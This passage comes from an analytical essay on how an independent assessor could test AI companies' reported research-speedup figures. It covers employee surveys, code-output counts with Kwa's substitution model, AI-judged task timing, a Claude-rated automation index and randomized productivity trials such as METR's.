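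Outside evidence may not be available for the next model. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months when METR wrote, whereas Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Outside evidence is even harder to get for a speedup figure, because the public never sees the work it describes. The assessor would have little except the company's survey, and would have to refuse to sign if the survey was inadequate.

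(No auditor could have accepted METR's terms, incidentally. Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It didn't, and it made no redactions, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.)

### Can people judge their own counterfactual?

Even with a perfect sample and a clear question, a survey would leave the main assumption untested, and Greenblatt's case against the fourfold figure is mostly about that assumption. In the Redwood Research essay, he guesses with low confidence that the uplift from Mythos Preview is about 1.55. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4. By his conversion, an uplift of 4 would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.55 about 1.2 times as fast, so the disagreement is material.

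There are good reasons to distrust the answers. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. One reply to Greenblatt's essay suggests that people with a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their week and now take minutes, but haven't yet noticed which slow task has replaced them. It also argues that even accurate individual answers don't add up to a speedup for the company, because one part of the work that AI hasn't sped up can hold back the rest. Greenblatt agrees, but doubts that this is the main reason for the gap.

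Anthropic doesn't fully stand behind the number either. It called the overall claim plausible but expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, and said that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. That would put an auditor in an odd position, since management would have published a figure without adopting it as an estimate. The assessor should ask for management's own best estimate and the reasons for it. Greenblatt asked for much the same thing, along with the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He later welcomed the extra detail in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

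Ignoring surveys altogether, as some people would, seems to go too far. The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, but argues that the trend is still informative unless the bias has been growing. The reported gain rose twelvefold in seven months, from 25% to 300%. If staff always report double the true gain, the true gain also rose twelvefold. But if they always add 40 percentage points, AI was slowing them down in September 2025, and we can't calculate a sensible growth rate. So even a constant bias can make the trend uninformative, and the samples also changed between surveys.

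The easiest improvement is to ask better questions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, although it admits that value is harder for people to think about. It also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. An assessor inside a company could check every high answer against the respondent's work, and would have access to much more of that work.

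METR also suggests asking managers or the company's productivity researchers, who may be more used to deciding whether AI tools are worth the money. They can compare several people's work and have less reason to exaggerate than people reporting on their own output. But a manager who sees only the finished experiment may have little idea how long it would have taken without AI, and one who approved a large AI budget would want it to have paid off.

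Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't typical. METR's staff, who know the research on overestimation, reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. They may be better judges or may be overcorrecting. The company could survey both a random sample and a well-informed group and publish the results separately.

Time diaries would replace some of the guesswork with records. Suppose a researcher claims a speedup of 4, and her diary shows that she spent 16 of her 40 hours that week on meetings and reading without AI. For the week to equal 160 hours of unaided work, she must have done 144 hours' worth in the other 24, which means working six times as fast whenever she used AI. The diary won't establish how long the work would have taken without AI, but it ties a vague claim to specific hours, and an assessor can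 ask for examples of work she did that fast.

The company could also calibrate the survey by asking staff to estimate their speedup on tasks it had timed both with and without AI, then using their average error to adjust the survey answers. The form of the adjustment matters as much here as it does for the trend. Subtracting 40 percentage points from the fourfold figure gives 3.6, while one reader who adjusted for METR's trial thought a figure of up to 1.5 was more likely. Errors on short, well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to errors over a month of research.

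METR suggests a more drastic test, asking people how much they would accept to give up AI for a month and then, with some probability, actually taking it away. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep the tools. METR considers this hypothetical answer weak evidence.

### What the assessor can attest

An assessor who has done all this can honestly sign a statement such as "In March, the company invited all 400 members of its research teams to answer the question printed below. Of these, 130 replied, and their median answer was 4." (The 400 is invented.) The staff list, the invitations and the raw responses would support every part of this statement, and a second assessor would almost certainly reach the same result.

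The statement is much weaker than "AI makes our researchers four times as productive". It only describes what 130 people answered, and it would still be true if all of them were wrong by a factor of two. None of the improvements above fully closes the gap between their answers and the actual speedup, although a calibrated survey with a high response rate would deserve more weight than a quick poll. The company should print the question and the response rate next to the number wherever the number appears, because otherwise readers will assume the attestation covers the speedup and not just the count of answers.

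## Testing figures drawn from task timing and work records

Work records don't rely on people's guesses, which are the main weakness of surveys. If Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (merging means adding a finished change to the shared code), an assessor can recount from a copy of the code. Converting lines of code into a speedup then requires judgment.

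### Converting code output into uplift

The most explicit attempt at this is the model that Kwa published in July 2026. He asked how much more research a person produces in total if their code output rises eightfold, given that coding is only part of the job. His simplest version combines code with everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

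β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he set at one half. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, the formula gives

researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This formula assumes a fixed degree to which code can substitute for other work. Kwa's more general version makes that degree a parameter, the elasticity of substitution (σ). The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. When σ is near zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. The simple formula is the case where σ equals 1.

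An accountant would recognize σ as an unobservable input. No log records it, and to measure it a company would have to vary the mix of coding and other work and see how research output changed, which nobody knows how to measure.

The general version also needs g, the number of times faster an hour of coding goes with AI. This differs from M because people change how they spend their time when coding gets easier. With β at one half and σ at 2, Kwa's equations reduce to

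uplift = (g + 1) ÷ 2

M = g² ÷ uplift

If M is 8, then g must be 4.83 and the uplift is 2.91. Setting σ to 0.5 instead raises g to 23.3 but lowers the uplift to 2.75. A fourfold change in σ, the unobservable input, therefore changes the uplift by only about 6 percent, which looks very reassuring for an assessor.

It is a coincidence, as Kwa explains. A higher σ makes extra code more valuable, because code can do more of the job by itself. But it also means that people will have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup per hour would explain the rise in the records. These two effects cancel out when M is about 7.4 (e²), and 8 happens to be close to that.

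The next figure, for the third quarter of 2026, was far from it. Anthropic's code output per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The table applies Kwa's equations to that figure and to the figures for the earlier quarters he lists, with β at one half throughout.

| Quarter | Code output (M) | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
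|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Q3 2026 | 45 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

In the second quarter, the choice of σ hardly affected the result. In the third, the highest result is more than three times the lowest. Under Kwa's approximation for small changes around σ = 1, the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ at a figure of 45 as at a figure of 8. The second-quarter result was robust to σ only because the figure was 8, so an assessor who had approved the method in July because σ "doesn't matter" would have had to start again in October.

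The difference could also affect a safety decision. By Greenblatt's conversion, the pace of research doubles at an uplift of about 3.5, which all three third-quarter results exceed. But Anthropic's safety threshold concerns overall progress, which also depends on training models with more computing power and doubles only at an uplift of about 5.3. The same code count would put Anthropic below 5.3 if σ is 0.5 and above it if σ is 1.

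### Records that would narrow the range

An assessor doesn't have to accept the whole range, because each value of σ also implies how researchers now divide their time. At M = 45, a σ of 0.5 implies that they spend only 4 percent of their time coding and code about 550 times as fast as before, while a σ of 2 implies that they spend 96 percent of their time coding. Neither seems likely at a research company. Kwa used the same reasoning at M = 8 to reject a σ of 0.3, which would have required coding to go 114 times as fast. Kwa also suggested measuring how Anthropic's staff spend their time.

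Suppose time diaries showed that coding takes between 30 and 70 percent of the week. The range at M = 45 would shrink from 3.7–12.2 to about 5.6–8.1. This is still wide, but if β is one half, the whole range lies above the 5.3 needed to double overall progress (as opposed to the 3.5 for research alone). Time diaries are fairly inexpensive, and they could settle whether the speedup is large enough to double overall progress, which thousands of pages of code could not.

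The calculation requires someone to decide whether an hour spent reading an AI agent's summary of its own code counts as coding, a question that did not arise in 2024. It also assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa doubts this, partly because writing code with AI is fun, so people may do more of it than is best for their research.

β deserves at least as much attention as σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. With σ at 1 and M at 8, the uplift is 2.3 if β is 0.4 and 3.5 if β is 0.6. That spread is much wider than the one σ produced, even though β moved only 0.1 either way. At M = 45, the same two values of β give 4.6 and 9.8.

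Asking around is a reasonable basis for a figure in a blog post that discloses the method, but it wouldn't be for a signed figure. Unlike σ, β is a fact about the past, so old calendars, project trackers and activity logs could supply some evidence of it. A company that expects to publish speedup figures for years should collect that evidence now, while the people who worked there in 2024 can still explain the records.

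The model also leaves out any help that AI gives with other work, and correcting for this raises the figure. If AI makes planning, writing and analysis 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Verbose and low-value code

Even if lines of code are counted correctly, those written with AI may not be comparable to those written without it, because AI may use more code than a person would to do the same thing. The best evidence Kwa had came from METR's early 2025 trial, in which ten developers completed some tasks with AI allowed and some without. They added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy, and ten people using early 2025 tools are weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026.

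If it were right, the eightfold rise would be about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 2.1. If half the remaining code were also worthless, perhaps because staff built tools that nobody uses, the rise would be 2.2-fold and the uplift about 1.5. Together, these two corrections, neither of them far-fetched, would remove most of the gain.

Some of the code may also be useful but unimportant. Kwa tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly. If researchers had split their coding time evenly between the two kinds, an eightfold rise in lines would mean that they wrote routine code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.49. Across the splits he considers plausible, it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

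He concludes that the uplift from coding agents was probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and notes that others at METR disagree. He has a decent argument that verbosity can't explain most of the rise in output. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier, so the climb from 2.5 to 8 times must have come mostly from something else. That argument gets weaker as people stop reading the code, because they would no longer notice if it became more verbose.

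An assessor inside the company could do much better. Experienced engineers could take a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026, cut each one down to the shortest version that still works, and compare how much they removed between the two years. The assessor could also check, three months later, whether anyone had run the code or used its results. Neither test needs a counterfactual, and together they would replace the two weakest guesses in the calculation.

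### From 8 times to 45 times

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, reported code output grew by a factor of 2.3 and then 1.4. It then grew by a factor of 5.6 in a single quarter. An auditor would look first at a sudden break from trend like this, and would start by asking whether the company still counts the same thing. Better models and larger teams of agents could also have caused the jump.

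In June, Anthropic described its figure as lines of code merged per engineer per day. According to Infobae, the filing refers to daily code contributed per engineer. The different wording could reflect a change of definition, but the chart in the June essay also uses the word "contributed", so it may not.

The June essay shows why the difference could matter. In it, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. It explained in a footnote that company leaders' higher estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code. The filing puts Claude's share of "code contributions" in September at over 90 percent. Claude may have written more of the merged code by then, or the newer figure may cover a wider range of code.

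A made-up example shows the effect a wider range could have. In 2024, an engineer merges 100 lines of code a day and writes another 100 lines of throwaway scripts. In 2026, she merges 1,500 lines a day and writes another 3,000 lines of scripts.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code in both years | 1,500 ÷ 100 | 15 |
| All code in both years | 4,500 ÷ 200 | 22.5 |
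| All code in 2026, merged code in 2024 | 4,500 ÷ 100 | 45 |

The top two rows are both valid measures of slightly different things. The bottom row is an error that the company could easily make if it improved its tracking in 2026 and had no matching data for 2024.

Under AS 2501's rule on changed methods, the assessor would ask why the company adopted any new definition, then ask it to recalculate the second-quarter figure using the third quarter's definition and the third-quarter figure using the second's. If the second-quarter figure is 20 under the newer definition, output grew 2.25-fold over the summer rather than 5.6-fold. If it is still 8, the jump is real, at least as a count of lines. If the company can't produce either recalculated figure, it shouldn't put 8 and 45 on the same chart.

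The definition of "engineer" needs the same check. If some agents now merge code without a person starting the task, their lines would raise the total but not the number of engineers.

Claude's exact share of the code offers another test. If it were 92 percent, the remaining 8 percent would be 3.6 times everything an engineer produced in 2024 (8 percent of 45). People who mostly direct AI are presumably not typing more than three times as much as they used to. So either Claude's share is closer to 98 percent, or the count includes a lot of code that neither Claude nor a person wrote, such as files generated by other software, and Anthropic could find out which in an afternoon.

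### Timing tasks with AI judges

Task timing needs no conversion from lines to output, because the estimate is already in hours of work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of crashes in tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, that is a speedup of about 8 to 12 times. But Anthropic picked this one incident as an illustration, and a usable figure would need a fair sample.

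Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried this on 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read a description of each change and a sample of its code. Each model then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would have needed to produce exactly that change without AI. Epoch used the median of the three estimates.

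Epoch didn't know how many hours the engineers had actually worked, so it couldn't calculate a speedup. Instead, it added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on a change. Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so a daily total above 24 suggests that AI did some of the work.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
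|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise in 2026 is clear, but its size depends on the starting point. In its headline, Epoch compares 8 percent with 2 percent a year earlier, but the 2 percent is two days out of 101. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, the increase is more than elevenfold.

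The judges agree very well about which changes are bigger, but less well about how big they are. On the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true hours were double the estimates, a day now estimated at 12 hours would become 24, and the share of seemingly impossible days in the latest quarter would rise from 8.2 to 25.1 percent. In a test on 20 changes, giving the judges more time to think changed the median estimate by only about 10 percent, so the estimates are fairly stable, though they could still be wrong.

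Epoch asks readers to treat its results only as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently. For example, an engineer might use AI to support six file formats, which would have taken 30 hours by hand. Without AI, the engineer might have supported only the two formats that people use, which would have taken 9 hours.

That reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the judges estimate the 30 hours correctly. If they underestimate, the true saving can be higher than the supposed upper bound. The dates can also mislead, because an engineer who spends Monday to Wednesday thinking and records all her code on Thursday would be credited with 30 hours of work on Thursday, even if she used no AI. Epoch infers the days from when contributors saved their code and has no independent record to check them against.

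A company could fix several of these problems. It has activity logs that show roughly when people worked, and it may have old projects with recorded hours from before AI tools were any good. The assessor could give those projects to the judges and compare their estimates with the recorded hours. METR validated a similar method and found that the models' predictions were consistently within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates. Epoch warns that this result does not carry over directly to its own numbers, because METR's judges read full records of AI agents at work. Even a good result on old code would leave some doubt, because a judge that mistakes long code for difficult code will estimate hours well for human work but overestimate them for AI work.

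The assessor also has to compare hours that cover the same activities. Epoch's judges leave out meetings and waiting for reviews, so dividing their hours by a full working day that includes meetings would understate the speedup.

### A share of the work, rated by Claude

Anthropic used work records differently to support its statement that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 types of work, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned each task a level on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

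The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between staff and AI. No work had reached AL5.

Converting these shares into a speedup requires more assumptions, and the headline share affects the result less than the share of work done in collaboration. Suppose the percentages reflect how long the work took before AI, work led by Claude goes ten times as fast, and the least automated 10 percent goes no faster. The remaining 64 percent is done in collaboration. If collaboration makes that work 1.5 times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. If collaboration makes it 3 times as fast, the overall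 speedup is 2.9. With collaboration at 1.5 times, making the work led by Claude 100 times as fast instead of 10 would raise the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 1.9.

The assumption about weights may also be wrong. The 378 types could be weighted equally, by number of tasks, or by the hours people spend on them today. Weighting by today's hours would give little weight to a task that Claude has cut from a week to ten minutes, so the index could understate automation where it was greatest. Since the sample comes from July, an assessor would also want to know how Anthropic rated February's work, and whether it did so at the time or in retrospect.

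Auditors give less weight to a pricing service that the company's management can significantly influence. Anthropic has this kind of influence over the rater, a Claude model that it trains, instructs and supplies with evidence. Using a separate Claude model for the final rating may catch some careless mistakes, but it doesn't make the rating independent of Anthropic. The comparison doesn't imply that anyone has manipulated the result. An unintended bias, such as regularly crediting Claude with work that a person had planned in conversation, would distort the result just as much.

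Anthropic has shown that it can test for this sort of thing. For its June essay, it took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. A judge that simply liked AI answers could have produced that result, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This is reassuring about that judge on that task, and the automation index needs something similar:

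- People who know the work, but haven't seen Claude's ratings, could rate a random sample. With 200 tasks and a true share of 26 percent, their result would usually fall between 20 and 32 percent, so this would expose a large lean but not a small one.
- A model from another developer could rate the same tasks from the same evidence. Agreement would be only moderately comforting, because models from different companies can share a blind spot.
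- The assessor could hide the dates and mix February's tasks with August's, so that a rater who expects growth can't supply it. Slipping in some tasks twice would show whether the rater is consistent, and slipping in some that the assessor had watched staff carry out would show whether it is right.
- For a smaller sample, someone should go back to the original messages and logs and talk to the people involved. Otherwise the human raters will be reading Claude's account of the work, and will repeat any mistake in it.

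The sample could also be skewed, because AI agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, while researchers can settle a project's direction in conversation and leave no record. An index built from documents will therefore tend to miss the work that AI does least. Having staff keep diaries on a few randomly chosen days would give some idea of how much is missing.

Anthropic will presumably want to use a better Claude model as the rater next year. That would change the method, and the remedy is again to have the new rater re-rate the old sample before anyone compares the two years.

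### OpenAI's measures of agent work

OpenAI's September figures on its own research mostly don't require an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but some depend on an AI rater. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People still had to step in often, including at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group.

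An assessor couldn't count an agent's success on a six-hour task as six hours saved. If the researcher spent two hours correcting the agent, the saving was at most four hours, and the six-hour figure was itself an estimate.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 75 percent, but the true rate could be from 60 to 80 percent. Leaving them out does little harm if their share stays the same, but it could create a false trend if the classifier gets better at recognizing success. The assessor should ask how many tasks were left out each month.

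The number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record at OpenAI in August. This is a closer measure of research output than lines of code. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, and more chips would allow more experiments even if AI agents had contributed nothing.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. This is a reason not to read too much into total usage, because if people still make nearly all the plans, planning could hold back the rest of the work however many hours the agents run.

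The least impressive item, a drop in requests for help at OpenAI, may be the most persuasive, because the researchers who stopped asking weren't trying to produce a statistic. Researchers have been posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel staffed by people, and an assessor could check this. The drop can't be converted into a speedup figure.

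## Estimating the speedup independently: randomized trials and later events

In a randomized trial, people do some of the work without AI and researchers time them, whereas a survey or a count of code requires someone to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A trial run by the assessor serves as an independent estimate in the auditing sense. If the company runs the trial, the assessor can test it like any other part of the company's process.

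### What random assignment adds

Comparing tasks that people chose to do with AI to tasks they chose to do without it can give a badly wrong estimate of the speedup. Suppose half of a researcher's tasks take 2 hours and the other half take 10, and AI makes no difference to either. If she uses AI for the short tasks and does the long ones by hand, she would calculate a fivefold speedup from her records.

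If a coin flip decides which tasks she does with AI, both groups will contain a similar mix of short and long tasks, so both will average about 6 hours and the records will correctly show no speedup. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to AI rather than to existing differences between the groups. Chance can still produce some difference, but researchers can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

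A trial measures how long similar tasks take by hand, on average, when similar people do them in the same months, not how long any particular AI-assisted task would have taken. That makes the estimate closer to a Level 2 fair value than a Level 3 one, like the price of a rarely traded bond estimated from similar bonds that do trade. The comparison gets weaker as the company applies the result to work less like the tasks in the trial.

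### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The tasks averaged two hours and METR paid $150 an hour, so the developers' time cost roughly $74,000.

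When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer than without AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. That is a speedup of 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). Those tools are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up or slows down developers now.

The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still important. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39 percent and 54 machine learning experts predicting an average of 38 percent.

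The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they believed AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, when the measured speedup was 0.84, so AI had slowed them down. An assessor therefore shouldn't trust a researcher's estimate of her own speedup just because she is good at planning projects.

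The slowdown also shows why neutral criteria matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

The trial provides much of the evidence an assessor would need to rely on it. Developers defined the tasks before they were randomly assigned, so using AI couldn't inflate the result through split tasks or longer code. Developers also recorded their screens. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings, and developers hadn't used AI in about 16 percent of the recorded tasks where they could have. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it.

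A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent, not 19. Judging by the developers' predictions, the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, and METR adjusted for that. The adjustment is sensible, but it changes the result by 15 percentage points, so an assessor would want proof that the researchers chose the method before seeing the data.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, for example, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Someone starting a small project from scratch might have gained a lot from the same tools.

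*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results could differ if others repeated the trial. If the effect of AI varies between settings as much as the effects in medical and economic trials do, another trial could plausibly find anything from a 55 percent cut in the time work takes to a 193 percent increase. METR's own interval is much narrower because it doesn't cover that variation. An AI company therefore can't take its speedup figure from a trial of other people doing other work, especially since its staff are presumably much better than most at using AI.

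### Why the follow-up trial was so hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported separate results for the two groups.

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
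|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than estimated, because the people and tasks AI would have helped most were missing from the data.

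More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent of them said they held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Withholding even a few such tasks can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a tenth of a developer's tasks take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and the rest take 5 hours either way. Her average task takes 6.5 hours by hand and 4.7 with AI, a speedup of about 1.4. If she submits only the other nine tenths, the trial will show no speedup. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias, but the bias can still be large if AI speeds up those tasks much more than the rest.

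METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks this increased refusals, but it attributes most of the increase to developers expecting more from AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks assigned to be done without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

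Developers also told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they used agents in parallel. A developer might spend 30 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 3 hours that the agent runs. If she reports 3 hours, the task appears to take six times as long as if she reports 30 minutes. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents.

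METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An assessor should reach the same conclusion. The refusals are like missing invoices, because nobody can assume that the missing ones resemble those on file.

TFD's blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found some support for METR's explanation. The overall speedup was 6 percent, but it was 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. All of these figures are far below fourfold, though they can't include the tasks that developers never submitted.

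### Newer trials

The newest trial avoids the refusals by not asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, all participants had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours, not counting time when only the AI was working. The Fable 5 users matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 users after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8.

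This task is close to AI research, and METR can measure the script's running time without asking anyone how productive they felt. But it is only one task, and the 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast at this task as they would have been without AI, then Fable 5 made them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast, then Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast.

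A company could run a series of such trials and multiply the results, testing each model against the one before and the oldest model against no AI while people are still willing to work without AI. But errors would compound. If each of five results is 10 percent too high, the combined speedup is 61 percent too high.

Other researchers still include a group without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which people reproduce the results of published papers with or without Codex running GPT-5.4. Web searches can return AI summaries, so participants without AI have to add a code to every Google query to suppress them. METR's first trial allowed ordinary search engines, but this probably mattered less in early 2025.

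A study with no comparison group gives an assessor much less evidence. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports on twelve researchers who used AI during a 100-minute session. Because no group worked under the same conditions without AI, the study can't separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure or unclear roles, as its authors acknowledge. Many companies' internal pilots probably have the same weakness.

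An assessor would most want a trial that covers an AI company's research staff doing their normal work, but none of these trials does.

### Choosing a design

METR has proposed several ways to redesign its trial. The table compares them with its original design and adds the option of randomizing whole teams.

| Design | What it measures | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize tasks that people choose | The effect on real tasks | People withhold the tasks that AI helps with most |
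| Give everyone fixed tasks | The effect on an identical job | Someone has to choose tasks that represent the company's research |
| Run a short, intensive trial | The effect on tasks, with fewer refusals | Higher pay, and too little time for long projects |
| Randomize people | A person's whole output, including changes in what they choose to do | More people refuse, and the trial needs more participants |
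| Randomize teams | Output after review and coordination | Few companies have enough teams for a precise result |

Studies that use fixed tasks are fairly cheap if nobody has to do the tasks without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates a cost of about $10,000 for each new model, using 50 tasks that take an average of one hour with AI. Testing experts in a field like AI research might cost ten times as much. But this design estimates how long the tasks would take without AI, so it still depends on an unobservable input. If AI makes people four times as fast, measuring the time without AI would take another 200 hours, or about $40,000 at the same hourly rate.

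A proper comparison therefore slows research more when the speedup is larger. Suppose a company has its researchers do a tenth of their tasks without AI for two weeks. The full set of tasks takes 5 percent longer if the speedup is 1.5, and 30 percent longer if it is 4. A company that believes it has a fourfold speedup has a good reason to refuse the trial, but a company might also refuse because it fears the result, and an assessor can't tell which from the refusal alone.

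Unlike METR, though, an AI company can make participation part of the job, choose tasks from its own project list before anyone knows which ones will be done without AI, and use activity logs instead of asking people for their hours. Two weeks of slower work is a serious loss, but it seems reasonable for a figure that could determine the company's safety duties.

Randomizing people captures more of AI's benefit than randomizing tasks, because a researcher who has AI all month may take on different projects. Measuring that benefit requires comparing the value of the different projects. METR also warns that this design makes refusals worse and gives less precise results with the same number of people.

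Randomizing by team is even better in principle, because one person's faster coding may just give her colleagues more to review. But suppose a company has 20 teams, gives AI to 10 of them, and finds that those 10 produce 1.5 times as much per person. If productivity normally varies by about 40 percent from team to team, the confidence interval would run from about 1 to 2.2. Teams also share code, so those without AI would benefit from what the others built with it.

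Another way to avoid asking people to work without AI is to use what they achieved before. In July, METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors implied that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then let AI agents attempt the speedrun and looked for the budget at which people would have done equally well.

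After more than $10,000 of spending, that budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Each 1 percent improvement took roughly $2,500 of human effort, so $3,000 would have produced about 1.2 percent. METR concluded that agents working alone weren't dramatically speeding up progress on this problem. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the result is already somewhat dated.

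This method gives a dollar figure for the human alternative, but the figure comes mainly from two interviews. The method also covers only agents working alone, whereas a speedup figure describes people working with AI. METR says a trial comparing work with and without AI would be the ideal way to measure that speedup, but is difficult to organize.

### Why a faster task may not mean a faster company

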